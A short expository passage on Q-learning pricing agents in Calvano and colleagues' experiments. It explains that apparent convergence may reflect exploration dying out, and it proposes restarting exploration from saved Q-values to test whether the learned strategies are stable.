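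A rule may also stop changing only because exploration has died out. At the middle of the range that Calvano and colleagues tested, each firm chose a random price only about 35 times in the last 100,000 rounds of an average session, far too rarely to revisit most of its 3,375 Q-values. A harder test is to restart a small amount of exploration from the saved Q-values. If the firms return to the same strategies, the outcome is stable under continued exploration. If they drift to other prices or start cycling through strategies, the original convergence came from the exploration schedule.
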